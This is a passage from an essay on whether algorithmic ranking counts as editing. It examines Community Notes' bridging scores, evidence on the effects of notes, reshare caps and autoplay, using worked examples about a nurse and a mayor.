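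If no opponents had rated note A, any note term and viewpoint that added up to 0.8 would have fitted the ratings equally well. The software chooses among such combinations by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for note terms as for viewpoints. It would therefore attribute most of the approval to viewpoint and give the note a term of only about 0.13, which is why supporters can't get a note published just by rating it in large numbers.

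### What the notes achieve

Agreement between opponents seems to be a fairly good sign that a note is accurate. Allen and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged about 97% of them accurate. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that notes also reduce sharing. Once a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have.

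But the notes often come too late. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting had happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes people had written on X had never been shown. Some of those were bad, but others were accurate notes on subjects where the two sides wouldn't agree.

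There is much less evidence about using this method to order a whole feed. The re-ranking experiments that favoured civil posts were based on a post's wording, not on who approved of it. An error would also harm the author more, because a bridging feed would push down any post that only one side liked, whereas X leaves the mayor's post up whether or not it shows the note.

### When one side is right

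The main objection to bridging is that it favours consensus over justified dissent. In the example, the note term is the average of the two groups' approval, minus 0.2. Suppose a third note correctly reports that the council counted the cost of a new car park as part of the pool's losses. Every supporter finds it helpful, but only 15% of opponents do, because it embarrasses them. Its note term is 0.375, so X doesn't show it. A vaguer note saying that estimates of the pool's losses vary gets 65% approval from each group, scores 0.45 and appears.

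Defenders can reply that the alternatives have the same problem. A simple vote would have let the larger group publish the accusation about the mayor's friend, and an expert who picks notes can also be wrong or partisan. This reply is convincing for factual notes, where evidence sometimes persuades opponents, but less so for moral arguments. Few campaigns against an established injustice began with approval from both sides, and a feed that ranked them by cross-party approval would have kept them near the bottom.

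Bridging also protects only the groups that the software detects. Community Notes' basic model places all raters on a single line that follows the deepest split among them. Supporters and opponents of the pool might both approve of a post demanding that the police keep teenagers out of the park. The post would then score very well as a bridge between the two camps, even though teenagers would probably object to it.

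By the four tests, bridging is editing. The software selects which notes to show, and a note's content affects its chances through the raters' responses. The rule also rests on the view that notes deserve to be shown when people across a political divide approve of them. The raters judge individual notes, while X sets the formula and the threshold and publishes both, so anyone can criticise them. Without siding with the nurse or the mayor, X has favoured people who want to persuade their opponents over people who want to rally their own supporters, which some campaigners will reasonably resent.

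### Limits that apply to everyone

A company can also leave the ranking alone and limit how posts spread, or how long people keep watching. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so its limits can't depend on their content. In April 2020 it stopped people from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said the number of these messages fell by 70%.

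Twitter tried a gentler measure before the 2020 US election, prompting people who pressed the retweet button to add a comment first. Retweets and quotes together fell by 20%, according to the company, but many of the added comments were a single word. Twitter dropped the prompt that December.

A rule that applies equally to every viewpoint can still determine which view reaches more people. In 2021 the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, urged Facebook to remove the share button from posts that had already gone through two rounds of resharing. Suppose the nurse has 300 followers. Thirty of them reshare her post to 300 people each, and after that one viewer in a hundred does the same. If nobody sees it twice, the successive rounds reach 300, 9,000, 27,000 and 81,000 people, or 117,300 in all. The mayor has 40,000 followers, ten of whom reshare his post to 300 people each.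 It goes no further, so it reaches 43,000. With the limit in place, the nurse loses the last round and reaches 36,300, while the mayor still reaches 43,000. The limit applies regardless of anyone's view on the pool, but it puts the mayor ahead because it takes little reach from people who already have a large audience.

Resharing also spreads some kinds of material, such as political news, more than others, as the 2020 election experiments found. A company that knows this can't call the rule neutral between subjects, even if it is neutral between parties.

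A cap on resharing, like a chronological feed, fails the content test, so it is hard to call it an editorial decision. That could change depending on why the company imposes the cap. When Facebook reduced the weight of reshares to limit misinformation, it treated how a post spread as a sign of what the post contained. A company that caps resharing for the same reason is acting partly on a view of the content, even though its software never examines the content.

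Autoplay is even further from editing. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) studied 76 Netflix users and found that those who turned autoplay off watched about 20 minutes less a day. Turning autoplay off doesn't select any content, so it fails the first test, though it rests on a view about how people should spend their time.

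Regulators don't always separate such features from ranking. In July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram break the Digital Services Act through design that encourages addictive use, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Fabbri reports that the design features it criticised include "highly personalised recommendations". If Meta only turned off autoplay, the nurse's posts would stay where the ranking had put them, but making recommendations less personal would change what people see.
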